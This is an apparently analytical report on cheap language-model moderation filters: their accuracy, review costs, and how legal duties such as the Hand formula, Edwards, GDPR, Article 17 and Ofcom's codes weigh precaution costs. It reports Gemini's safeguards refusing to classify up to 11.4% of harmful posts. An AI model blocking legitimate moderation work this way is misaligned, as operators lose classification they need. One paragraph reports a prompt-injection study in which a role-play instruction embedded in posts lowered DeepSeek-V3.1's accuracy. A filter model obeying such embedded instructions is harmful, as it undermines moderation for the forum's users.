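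The two studies had conflicting results for models that specialise in safety. All four that Hu tested had lower false alarm rates than the average general-purpose model, while Majumdar and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of general-purpose models may explain the difference, since most of Hu's had 7 to 9 billion parameters and Majumdar and colleagues used larger, newer ones. A firm therefore can't infer a filter's error rate from the category it is sold under.

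### Detailed rules and past decisions

An operator can try to reduce these errors by giving the model more information. Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the first, they gave the models Bluesky's policy at increasing length, from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words with principles, detailed scope and exceptions. The extra detail roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, with little added delay.

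In the second, the models saw the short definitions and ten past decisions for each label. Typical past decisions worked best. With them, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.59, versus 0.60 with the full written policy. Gemma 4's recall rose to 92%, but its false alarm rate also rose, to about 5%.

Using past decisions made filtering slower and more expensive. When the researchers picked the cases most similar to each new post, Gemma 4's average time per post rose from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds. It slowed down because many of the cases contained pictures, each post needed several calls, and the cases changed with every post, so the model couldn't reuse earlier work. Across ten models, the average false alarm rate was also higher with the most similar cases (28.7%) than with typical ones (13.6%). Even typical cases raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark from $63 to $2,001.

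Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had more success using past decisions. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read a written rule and return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. In three of their tests, the model had to identify the exact rule a text broke or indicate that it broke none. The table shows how often each model was right with the written rules alone and with five similar past decisions added.

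| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Half of the comments in the Reddit tests broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50%. Given only the written rules, Jev scored slightly below 50% on the wider set. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 reached 57.7% at best, according to the test makers' results, which Mazzoni and Failla quote. The scoring is stricter than many forums need, since they only need to know whether a post breaks some rule. The innocent comments also came from the same discussions as the bad ones, which makes the test harder. But these are the local rules of real communities, and a custom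 filter is supposed to be able to apply them.

The two studies used past decisions differently. Majumdar and colleagues replaced most of the written policy with them, while Mazzoni and Failla added five short texts to the policy. A forum with a good archive may therefore benefit from adding a few cases to its prompt. A new forum has no archive, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that an older forum's archive may teach the model the forum's past inconsistencies.

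### Rules that conflict with a model's training

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) covers two situations that simpler tests leave out. It evaluates more than 20 models, most of them from 2025, on 3,400 texts. Three language models supplied most of the labels, and people decided the cases where all three gave different labels.

The first 1,400 texts often break several rules at once, and the models had to name every violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when the researchers pooled all its answers, but 0.54 when they gave every category equal weight. Insults appear 575 times in the set and drug abuse 34 times, so the pooled score mostly reflects performance on common violations. A forum that deletes a post for any violation loses little if the filter misses a second one. The omission matters when the violations call for different responses, as when a post contains an insult that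 deserves a warning and a threat that the forum should report to the police.

The rules for the other 2,000 texts depended on the setting. The shopping rules ban all insults in reviews, while the e-sports rules let viewers trade ordinary insults in chat but ban certain kinds of hatred and discrimination. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the e-sports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model flags offensive words even when the rules permit them. Zentropi's training method for CoPE is meant to prevent this error.

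A second explanation is that far fewer texts break the e-sports rules than the shopping rules, because general insults are the most common violation in the set. This would have lowered precision even if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of permitted texts in both settings.

More reasoning did not reliably help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned before answering, its average delay rose from about 10 to 70 seconds. Its score for naming violations, weighting each category equally, fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but its average F1 under the changing rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

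Users can also write posts that attack the filter. A language model processes the post and the rule as the same kind of text, so a post may contain instructions to the model. This attack doesn't work on keyword lists, which only match words. When Dong and colleagues added text telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to play a role, its score for naming violations dropped from 0.57 to 0.42.

### When the same post gets different verdicts

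According to *Case as Judge*, a model's decision can depend on the length of the prompt and the position of the relevant passage, as well as the wording and layout of the policy. Hu tested one change of wording and one of layout on four models and three sets of test items. Rewording the instructions left a model's tendency to flag too much or too little unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four of them. An operator who tests a new wording therefore needs to test the answer layout too.

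The operator's rule is also only one of the instructions that a general-purpose model follows. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* describes a "prompt stack", in which the model maker's instructions take priority over those of the firm that uses the model. If the model maker changes its instructions, a forum's moderation decisions could change even though its rule has not. The paper also predicts that some communities will rewrite their rules in terms that the model handles well, so that the model starts to shape what they forbid.

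Two filters can be equally accurate and still disagree about many posts. If each gets 900 of 1,000 posts right, they disagree about 200 posts when their mistakes don't overlap, and about none when they make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) measures this disagreement by training the same model several times, changing only the random numbers that the training starts from. It counts a decision as arbitrary if another, equally good version of the model would have decided differently, which means that a post may have been deleted only because of the random numbers used in training.

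Separately built models differ in the same way. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both scored an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and they usually chose the same label. But Gemma 4 classified the sentence "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" as a threat, and Qwen 3.5 allowed it as political opinion. The policy contains passages that could support either decision.

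Two of the researchers then judged such disagreements independently. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Posts like these may have no correct answer for a more accurate filter to find, and the result depends on which model the forum uses.

### Harms that a home-made filter can't handle

An ordinary firm can write a filter rule for child sexual abuse images in an afternoon, but it can't lawfully collect the images it would need to measure how many the filter misses. It has to rely on a vendor or public body with special arrangements for handling the material.

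A commercial model may also refuse to classify the worst content. Majumdar and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash, given written instructions, declined at most 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. When the prompt also included past decisions and their explicit pictures, the model's built-in safeguards blocked 11.4% of those posts, most often sexual ones. The open models refused nothing under written instructions. A forum that uses a commercial model needs a plan for the posts it doesn't classify, which are likely to be among the most serious.

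Other harms depend on facts that the post does not contain. A filter can recognise a sexual picture of an adult, but it can't determine whether that person agreed to its publication. It can recognise an offer to sell medicine, but not whether the seller has a licence. When Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote the policies for training CoPE, they deliberately excluded any rule that depended on such facts, including whether a claim was true or what its author intended. CoPE's good scores therefore reflect its performance on rules that a reader can apply from the text alone. The filter for requests to undress people, described in the previous section, works because it catches every such request, regardless of consent.

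Some of the missing facts are elsewhere on the platform. "You know what happens next" may be a joke between friends or the tenth message from a stalker. Majumdar and colleagues gave neither their models nor their human labellers the surrounding conversation, the linked pages, or the author's other activity. They note that whether a post is rude can depend on the thread, and that the harmful material is often on the linked page. An operator could add the thread to the prompt, but would then pay to process it with every post.

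The speaker's identity can matter too. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how language models treat slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A word that is an insult from an outsider can be a greeting between friends, and it's often impossible to tell which from the text alone.

Models also misread context they are given. In the video study by Levi and colleagues, all six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two did the same with a video about a lawn care company titled "grass dealer". The Gemini models classified adult content about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys".

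### Sending only the doubtful posts to people

A forum can reduce its review costs by using the filter's decision when the model is confident and having people review the rest. How well this works depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu simulated a system in which people review the half of the items where the model is least confident. On the remaining items, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 25%.

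Mazzoni and Failla report that Jev was at least 80% confident about 71.9% of the ModerationBench posts, and right about 94.3% of those. The forum can't count on either figure, because about 30% of the posts in that test were unsafe. On a forum where only 0.5% of posts are unsafe, a filter that flagged nothing would be right 99.5% of the time.

To choose which decisions people should check, an operator has to estimate how much a mistake costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. Most of them work for Zefr, the company behind the video study. They assumed that a human review costs 64% as much as an undetected mistake. On the 1,500 videos, the first model was wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. Checking 100 decisions would cost as much as 64 mistakes and prevent at most 20, so it makes sense to check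 only the most doubtful ones.

Bachar and colleagues derived the cost of a mistake from the customers a company loses over it. They left out the harm to people who receive a threat the filter missed or whose posts are wrongly removed. An operator who counted that harm would check more posts.

Their system also lets the model output the reason for its uncertainty. One answer marks the evidence as insufficient and sends the post to a senior reviewer. Another marks the case as not covered by the rule and shows it to the people who write the policy. These answers don't supply the missing facts, but they can stop the model from guessing.

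### How human moderators compare

People make mistakes too, so a fair test compares a filter with the moderation a service would otherwise have. On the random posts in ModerationBench, Bluesky's combination of software and human moderators flagged no safe posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged 35% of the unlabelled lookalike posts unsafe, and the four leading models caught between 84% and 88% of those. The researchers also considered about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled harmful to be safe.

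Careful readers also disagree with each other. The two researchers who labelled the 1,000 random posts had agreed on detailed guidelines beforehand but initially differed on 31 posts, slightly more than the number they finally judged unsafe.

In the most direct comparison, the video study by Levi and colleagues, the professional reviewers beat every model on F1 and raised far fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the harmless videos, GPT-4o-mini about 9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 23%. Gemini's recall was slightly higher, at 98% against the reviewers' 97%. The study probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because a senior colleague who checked their work decided what counted as correct. All six models correctly classified one video, about a fictional serial killer, that the first reviewer had got wrong.

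Human moderators can also do things that accuracy scores don't measure. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that users must be able to contest a decision and that a model can't take responsibility for one, so models should only assist human moderators. It adds that volunteers who stop applying their community's rules gradually lose the knowledge that made them good at moderating.

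Filters and people work better together than either does alone. If reviewers as accurate as those in the video study checked the 4,880 posts that the forum's filter flags each month, they would remove about 873 of the 900 bad posts and wrongly remove about 96 innocent ones. The forum's £1,220 would therefore raise precision from 18% to 90%. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, because posts that a filter misclassifies are often hard for people to judge too.

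## How the price of a precaution enters a legal duty

The argument from cheap filters relies on a legal duty growing when the precaution gets cheaper. Whether a duty grows this way depends on how a legislature or court framed it. Four kinds of standard are common, and a single statute may combine several.

| Kind of standard | What the firm must do | What a fall in price does |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-balancing | Take a precaution if it costs little enough compared with the harm it would prevent | Can create a duty where there was none |
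| State of the art | Keep up with available technology, usually with some allowance for cost | Adds to the measures that the firm must consider |
| Fixed result | Achieve a stated outcome, such as removal within an hour | Makes compliance cheaper but leaves the duty unchanged |
| Size threshold | Meet the duty only if the firm is above a certain size or age | Nothing, until lawmakers move the threshold |

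### Weighing cost against harm

The best-known formula for balancing cost against harm comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when six of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

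The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability (P) that a barge will break away, the loss (L) if she does, and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

**B < P × L**

The probability varies with the circumstances. In wartime the harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly shifting barges, so Hand held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. Under this formula, a fall in the price of a precaution can create a duty even if the danger stays the same.

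English law has a stricter version. An underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal explained in 1949 that this meant the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

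A precaution can therefore cost more than the harm it prevents and still be compulsory. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this standard in workplaces, makes this point in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its inspectors. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) There is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but HSE gives rules of thumb from its nuclear safety directorate. A precaution may be required even if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. These guidelines date from 2001, and HSE is now reviewing them.

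The Online Safety Act has its own standard of proportionality, so neither test determines what a British forum must do. But the two tests show that what a legal duty requires can depend heavily on which costs a court counts and how much weight it gives them.

### A forum's filter under both tests

Suppose a forum faces a 1-in-50 chance each year of a £500,000 harm, after allowing for what user reports would prevent. The expected harm is £10,000 a year. A filter that would prevent it used to cost £60,000 a year in labels, retraining and engineering. With policy-as-prompt it costs £2,000 a year, mostly for time spent testing and maintaining the rule. Under the Hand formula, the forum now has a duty to use the filter, which it did not have at the old price.

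But checking the posts the filter flags costs another £14,640 a year, at the previous section's £1,220 a month. This brings the new filter's full cost to £16,640, which is more than the expected harm, so there is again no duty. Posts flagged by the older filter also needed checking, and the table assumes that both filters flag the same number of posts. It compares the Hand formula with the *Edwards* test at two of HSE's ratios.

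| Costs counted | Yearly cost | Hand formula (limit £10,000) | *Edwards*, ratio of 2 (limit £20,000) | *Edwards*, ratio of 10 (limit £100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, without review | £60,000 | No duty | No duty | Duty |
| New filter, without review | £2,000 | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Old filter, with review | £74,640 | No duty | No duty | Duty |
| New filter, with review | £16,640 | No duty | Duty | Duty |

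When the cost of review is included, the fall in price creates a duty only in the middle column. The new filter is still too expensive under the Hand formula, and at a ratio of 10 the forum already had to use the old one. HSE's ratios are for physical dangers, and a court might choose lower ones for online abuse. It might choose a high ratio for a threat to a child's life, and then the price of the software would hardly matter.

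The filter's accuracy now affects the result more than its price does. The Hand formula requires the new filter only if review costs less than £8,000 a year, which means the filter can wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of innocent posts. If the software were free, that limit would rise only to about 1.2%. The best general-purpose model in the tests by Majumdar and colleagues wrongly flagged about 1.5% of innocent posts.

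A filter also prevents only the harm from the posts it catches. If the harm is spread evenly over the bad posts, a filter with 80% recall prevents £8,000 of it. At a ratio of 2, the forum would have to spend up to £16,000. The filter and its review would cost slightly more than that, so the forum would not have to use the filter even under *Edwards*.

A volunteer forum pays no wages for the 81 hours of checking each month, but it could still count those hours as part of its sacrifice under the *Edwards* test, which includes time and trouble as well as money.

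### *The T.J. Hooper* and the state of the art

Fifteen years before the *Anna C* case, Hand had rejected the defence that nobody else in a firm's industry uses the new device. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces the opinion. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and a gale then sank the last barge in each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of weather reports. The two tugs missed the official radio forecasts because their masters' private radios were not working. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one company in the trade did so.

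Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts must decide what is required.

Hand relied on more than the price of a radio. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the crew warnings they could not get any other way. A small language model is cheap too, but most of the posts it flags may be innocent, and a forum can also learn of bad posts from its users. A tug that sheltered from a storm that never came lost only some hours, whereas a filter's false alarm may delete a post by someone who did nothing wrong.

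American courts have followed the case in other industries, but with some caution. Go Syfert lists a later decision that describes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely do so. In another listed decision, *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), the court warned against finding that an entire industry has lagged without good reason.

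Hand wrote that when some firms had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". Britain's HSE, by contrast, tells its inspectors not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate the practice and recognise it as good practice. A large platform's use of custom filters would therefore help a claimant before a judge like Hand, but would not by itself persuade an HSE inspector that a small firm had to use them too.

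HSE expects firms to review new methods from time to time, and IMechE's *How engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* recommends regular reviews because technologies and their prices change. The duty can also shrink, because HSE accepts weaker controls if evidence shows that a danger is smaller than people thought.

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, to build suitable safeguards into their systems. In doing so, they must take into account "the state of the art, the cost of implementation", the nature of the processing and the risks to people. Article 32 lists similar factors for data security.

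The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on Article 25 that the reference to the state of the art obliges controllers to keep up with technological progress. *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, points out that a measure that was once adequate may therefore become inadequate. It adds that controllers should plan for and spend whatever effective protection costs, though more expensive technology is not always more effective. On this reading, a firm may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but may not use cost as a reason to have none.

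*Russmedia*, a case about a Romanian classified advertising website, shows how demanding these articles can be. In 2018 someone posted an advertisement there falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) that the operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish them unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent copying.

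The Court based the checks on Articles 24 to 26 and the duty to prevent copying on Article 32, according to *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The ruling sets no price above which an operator may omit the checks. In one passage, whether a measure is appropriate depends on the nature and context of the processing and on the likelihood and severity of the risks, with no mention of cost. A custom filter would make only the first check cheaper, because it can't establish who placed an advertisement.

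Cheap filters may also lead platforms to filter more before any court requires it. In *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Daphne Keller (2026) finds little in the Russmedia ruling that would let other platforms distinguish themselves from the Romanian site. She argues that their safest course is to run whatever filtering is "economically feasible for them". More filtering becomes feasible as prices fall, so cautious platforms would do more of it even if the legal standard stayed the same.

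### Fixed results and size thresholds

Some duties apply whatever the cost of compliance. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a host one hour to remove a post after a national authority orders it to. A cheaper filter doesn't change this deadline, and it doesn't help much with meeting it, because the authority has already found the post. The host's main expense is having someone available to act at night and at weekends.

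A small change in wording can turn a duty to achieve a fixed result into one that weighs the cost of precautions. Without the defence of reasonable practicability, the Coal Mines Act would have required the Coal Board to secure the roadway whatever the cost, and the price of timber would not have affected its liability.

A size threshold also doesn't depend on the price of compliance. A firm small enough for a DSA exemption keeps it however cheap compliance becomes, unless lawmakers amend the exemption. Lawmakers often grant such exemptions because the same expense is a greater burden for a small firm, and cheap filters weaken that reason.

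### The cost of filters in the Copyright Directive

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, part of *Title IV Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, includes the cost of filters among the factors that determine a service's duty. It applies to services such as video-sharing sites that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users, and that organise and promote it for profit. If such a service has no licence for a work that a user uploads, it is liable for the infringement unless it proves that it did three things:

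- It made its best efforts to get a licence.
- It made its best efforts, to "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out works about which copyright holders had given it the necessary information.
- It acted quickly when a copyright holder reported an upload, and made its best efforts to prevent the same work from reappearing.

What counts as best efforts depends on the size and audience of the service, the type of works, and "the availability of suitable and effective means and their cost". So if a suitable filter becomes cheaper, a service that still doesn't use one will find it harder to prove that it made its best efforts.

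The fall in price described so far mostly concerns a different kind of filter from the one used to comply with Article 17. A service usually complies by comparing uploads with information from copyright holders, a method similar to hash matching. A language model with a written rule can describe a video clip but can't tell from the clip whether the uploader has a licence, so policy-as-prompt has done little to change the cost that matters most under the article.

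The same article gives young, small services some relief. The table shows which duties apply to a service without a licence.

| Service | Seek a licence | Remove works after a notice | Keep removed works from returning | Keep identified works out from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three years old, turnover below €10 million, up to 5 million monthly visitors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same age and turnover, more than 5 million monthly visitors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
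| All others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A start-up in the first row takes on two duties on its third anniversary in the EU market, regardless of what a filter costs. Cost is still one factor in how much the start-up must do to meet them.

In the European Commission's review of this relief, *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024), some copyright holders said that blocking and removal technology was affordable for every service, including start-ups. A representative of start-ups replied that removing content could be especially burdensome for small companies because it requires sophisticated technology. Nobody supplied evidence of what the technology cost. The Commission heard from 23 member states and 37 interested parties. Only one of the states had identified a service that qualified for the relief, and none of the interested parties was a content-sharing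 service.

The European Commission concluded that it had too little evidence to judge the relief. It must review the whole directive, but no earlier than 7 June 2026, and lower prices could then become a reason to narrow the relief. Meanwhile, the Commission's guidance allows young services with more than 5 million visitors to use simpler and cheaper tools than older services. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidance on Article 17 of Directive on Copyright* notes that the Commission's guidance is not legally binding.

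### Whether users' speech and privacy count as costs

The forum in the worked case could avoid the £14,640 review bill by letting the filter delete posts automatically. The forum's own cost would fall to £2,000, and the Hand formula would again require the filter. But at the same 2% false alarm rate, users would lose 47,760 innocent posts a year. If each is worth more than about 17 pence, the total burden exceeds the £10,000 of expected harm, and a court that counts only the firm's expenses would require filtering that does more harm than good.

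Hand's reasoning partly supports counting what other people lose. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he considered an employee's freedom as well as the owner's wage bill. The *Edwards* test fits the objection less easily, because a mine owner's money, time and trouble have little in common with the lost speech of thousands of strangers.

A deleted post would also be hard to value, because it may be a joke that nobody misses or a witness's account of a crime. A court that counted lost speech against a filter would also have to count the speech the filter protects, since threats and harassment drive people out of conversations too.

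EU lawmakers avoided that calculation in Article 17 by protecting lawful speech separately. Measures against infringement must not block lawful uploads, and users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Services must offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews decisions to block or remove an upload. Poland challenged the filtering duty as a violation of free expression, but the Court of Justice upheld the duty because of these safeguards, as Keller (2026) explains in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*.

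The Court treated protecting lawful uploads as a result that the service must achieve. Under Article 17, cost therefore partly determines what counts as a service's best efforts to block infringing works, but it doesn't affect the duty to leave lawful ones alone. A service can't justify using a filter that often blocks parodies on the grounds that it is cheap. The right to human review also adds a labour cost that rises with the number of disputed decisions.

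In *Russmedia* the Court focused on the woman's rights to privacy and data protection. Keller notes that the ruling mentions none of the safeguards that had led the Court to uphold the copyright rules. A 2025 article in Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, accuses the Court of requiring comprehensive monitoring of online communication without realising what that would mean for free expression. Whether such a duty conflicts with the ban on general monitoring is a separate dispute.

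Privacy can be a reason against checks as well as for them. The woman in the case needed protection from a stranger who used her photographs. But a site that verifies who places advertisements for sexual services also creates what Keller calls a de facto registry of sex workers, some of whom may turn to more dangerous ways of finding clients. Cheaper software does not reduce these harms.

Keller suggests that parties in later cases ask the courts to consider freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The Court has weighed the freedom to conduct a business in earlier cases about monitoring. It discussed neither freedom in *Russmedia*, so national courts may have room to do so. She doubts that this or any other single argument for limiting the ruling is fully convincing. In the meantime, she expects many platforms to remove lawful posts and broaden their terms of service to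 avoid being sued.

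## How Ofcom ties filtering duties to size, risk and cost

The Online Safety Act sets a cost-balancing duty, and the regulator, Ofcom, has added size thresholds to it. For its first codes, in December 2024, Ofcom published estimates of what hash matching for child abuse images would cost services of three sizes, and compared the cost with the value of preventing the abuse. These figures can be used to check how far a British filtering duty depends on the price of the software.

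### What "proportionate" means in the Act

Ofcom's *Annex 1-3 legal framework impact assessment and glossary* summarises the main duties in section 10 of the Act. A provider must take "proportionate measures" in the design or operation of its service to manage the risks found in its latest risk assessment. It must also have "proportionate systems and processes" to take illegal content down swiftly once it knows the content is there.

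Section 10 lists two factors as particularly relevant to what is proportionate: the findings of the risk assessment, including how likely and how severe the harm is, and the size and capacity of the provider. It doesn't list the price of a precaution, but price matters through capacity, because a social network may easily afford a £20,000-a-year system that could ruin a hobby site. The Act sets no ratio like the ones HSE uses for workplace dangers, so it leaves open how far a precaution's cost may exceed its benefit.

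The measures Ofcom recommends in its codes must similarly be proportionate and technically feasible for the kind and size of provider they apply to. Before recommending proactive technology, Ofcom must also consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. The Act prevents Ofcom from recommending that providers use such technology to analyse users' private communications.

### How risk and user numbers decide who is covered

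Each provider rates its own service as high, medium or low risk for each kind of harm, such as fraud, terrorism or grooming. According to Ofcom's *Our approach to developing codes measures*, the codes generally recommend more demanding measures for high-risk services, and several of the most robust measures apply to these services even when they are small. Ofcom also expects more of the largest providers than of smaller ones.

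Ofcom applies this approach to filters by setting thresholds for user numbers. A "large" service has more than 7 million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population. A second threshold is 700,000 users, a tenth of the first. The table shows how Ofcom combined size and risk in two of its measures.

| Service | Hash matching for child abuse images (December 2024) | Hash matching for intimate images (May 2026) |
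|---|---|---|
| More than 7 million monthly UK users | At medium or high risk | At medium or high risk |
| More than 700,000 | At high risk | At high risk |
| File storage or file sharing, any size | At high risk | At high risk |
| Mainly pornography, any size | No separate rule | At high risk |

A discussion forum with 50,000 users falls outside both measures, even if it is at high risk and the software is free. A file-sharing site with 500 users is covered if it is at high risk, whatever the software costs. Coverage therefore depends heavily on how honestly providers rate their own risk, although Ofcom can demand to see their assessments.

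The December 2024 codes recommended two uses of proactive technology on user-to-user services, both aimed at child abuse images. Besides hash matching, Ofcom recommended that certain services check links in posts against a list of web addresses known to hold such material. Ofcom had also proposed fuzzy keyword matching, which catches near-spellings of listed terms, to find material used in fraud, such as offers of stolen bank details. It dropped that measure from the final codes and returned to fraud detection in 2025.

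### What Ofcom assumed hash matching would cost

An annex to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) sets out the estimates. Ofcom started from median British pay and added 22% for employers' other labour costs, which gave an annual cost of £60,305 for a software engineer and £38,430, or about £20 an hour, for a content moderator. It doubled these figures for its high estimates because some firms, especially American ones, pay far more. At Ofcom's lower rate, the forum in the earlier examples would pay about £19,500 a year to check its flagged posts, compared with £14,640 at the assumed wage of £15 an hour.

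Ofcom then estimated four costs:

- **Building the system.** This takes an engineer between about two months and 18 months, plus as much time again from product managers, analysts and lawyers. The cost is £17,000 to £339,000. The shorter time is realistic for a service that connects to another company's matching tool, and the longer one for a service that builds its own.
- **Maintaining it.** Ofcom assumed a quarter of the building cost each year, or £4,000 to £85,000, for updates, new hash lists and a check of the settings at least every six months.
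- **Software, hardware and hash lists.** The minimum is £1,000 a year, based on the lowest membership fee of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose members get both a hash list and matching software. Ofcom assumed that the cost rises in line with the number of users, up to £1 million for a service that reaches everyone in the UK.
- **Reviewing matches and reporting them.** Ofcom took a service that already used hash matching and found that it made about 0.0004 reports per user a year, which is 311 reports for 700,000 users. Another service employed roughly one moderator for every 500 reports. For a high-risk service with 700,000 users, this works out at £18,000 to £55,000 a year.

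Ofcom applied these assumptions to three hypothetical services. Its published totals and formulas imply roughly the following breakdown of the yearly running cost.

| Yearly cost | High-risk file sharing, 70,000 users | High risk, 700,000 users | Medium risk, 7 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | £4,000–£85,000 | £4,000–£85,000 | £4,000–£85,000 |
| Software, hardware and hash lists | £1,000–£2,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
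| Review and reporting | £2,000–£5,000 | £18,000–£55,000 | £10,000–£35,000 |
| Ofcom's total | £8,000–£91,000 | £33,000–£150,000 | £118,000–£224,000 |

Software is a small part of the cost for the smallest service but, at the lower estimate, the largest part for the biggest one. Sellers charge by the size of the service, while an engineer needs about as long to connect a system to a website with 70,000 users as to one with 7 million. A fall in software prices would therefore save large services the most money, although the argument from cheap filters is that small services would see the most change.

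Ofcom acknowledges that these estimates are rough. Google argued that broad averages could not produce reliable figures and that Ofcom should consider individual services. Other respondents thought Ofcom had underestimated wages and maintenance. The European Commission, by contrast, had assumed that building a system to detect known images would take only 120 hours a year, less than half of Ofcom's shortest estimate. To check its estimate of review costs, Ofcom sent questions to six respondents and small providers. Two answered, and neither could say how much of its moderation spending went on hash matching. Their total moderation costs were broadly consistent with the model after Ofcom adjusted it to their size and risk, but this is a weak test of the estimate.

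### What Ofcom set against the cost

Ofcom put a money value on only one benefit of hash matching, a reduction in physical sexual abuse of children. When a service reports a match, the police may find the person who uploaded the image and protect a child. For the high-risk service with 700,000 users, the calculation ran as follows:

1. Ofcom estimated how many reports would contain enough information for the police to act on. It counted only 40% of them, because it can't recommend scanning private messages. That left 32 a year.
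2. It estimated that each such report protects about 0.1 of a child, so the service's reports would protect about three children a year.
3. It valued each case at £107,731, from a Home Office estimate of what abuse costs the victim and society, adjusted for inflation. The yearly benefit is £314,000.

The table gives Ofcom's results over ten years, with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year. The two figures in each range come from Ofcom's low-cost and high-cost assumptions.

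| Hypothetical service | Costs | Benefits | Benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing, 70,000 users | £73,000–£997,000 | £527,000 | 7.2 to 0.5 |
| High risk, 700,000 users | £262,000–£1,433,000 | £2,826,000 | 10.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium risk, 7 million users | £883,000–£1,971,000 | £6,224,000 | 7.1 to 3.2 |

Benefits fall below costs only for the small file-sharing service at the highest cost, and Ofcom thinks such a small firm is very unlikely to spend that much.

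Ofcom's benefit estimates for the two larger services seem slightly too high. They are almost exactly nine times the yearly benefit, which suggests that Ofcom discounted the costs but not these benefits. If it had discounted both in the same way, the benefit-to-cost ratios would be about 8.8 to 1.6 for the service with 700,000 users and 5.8 to 2.6 for the one with 7 million. Hash matching would still be worth its cost for both.

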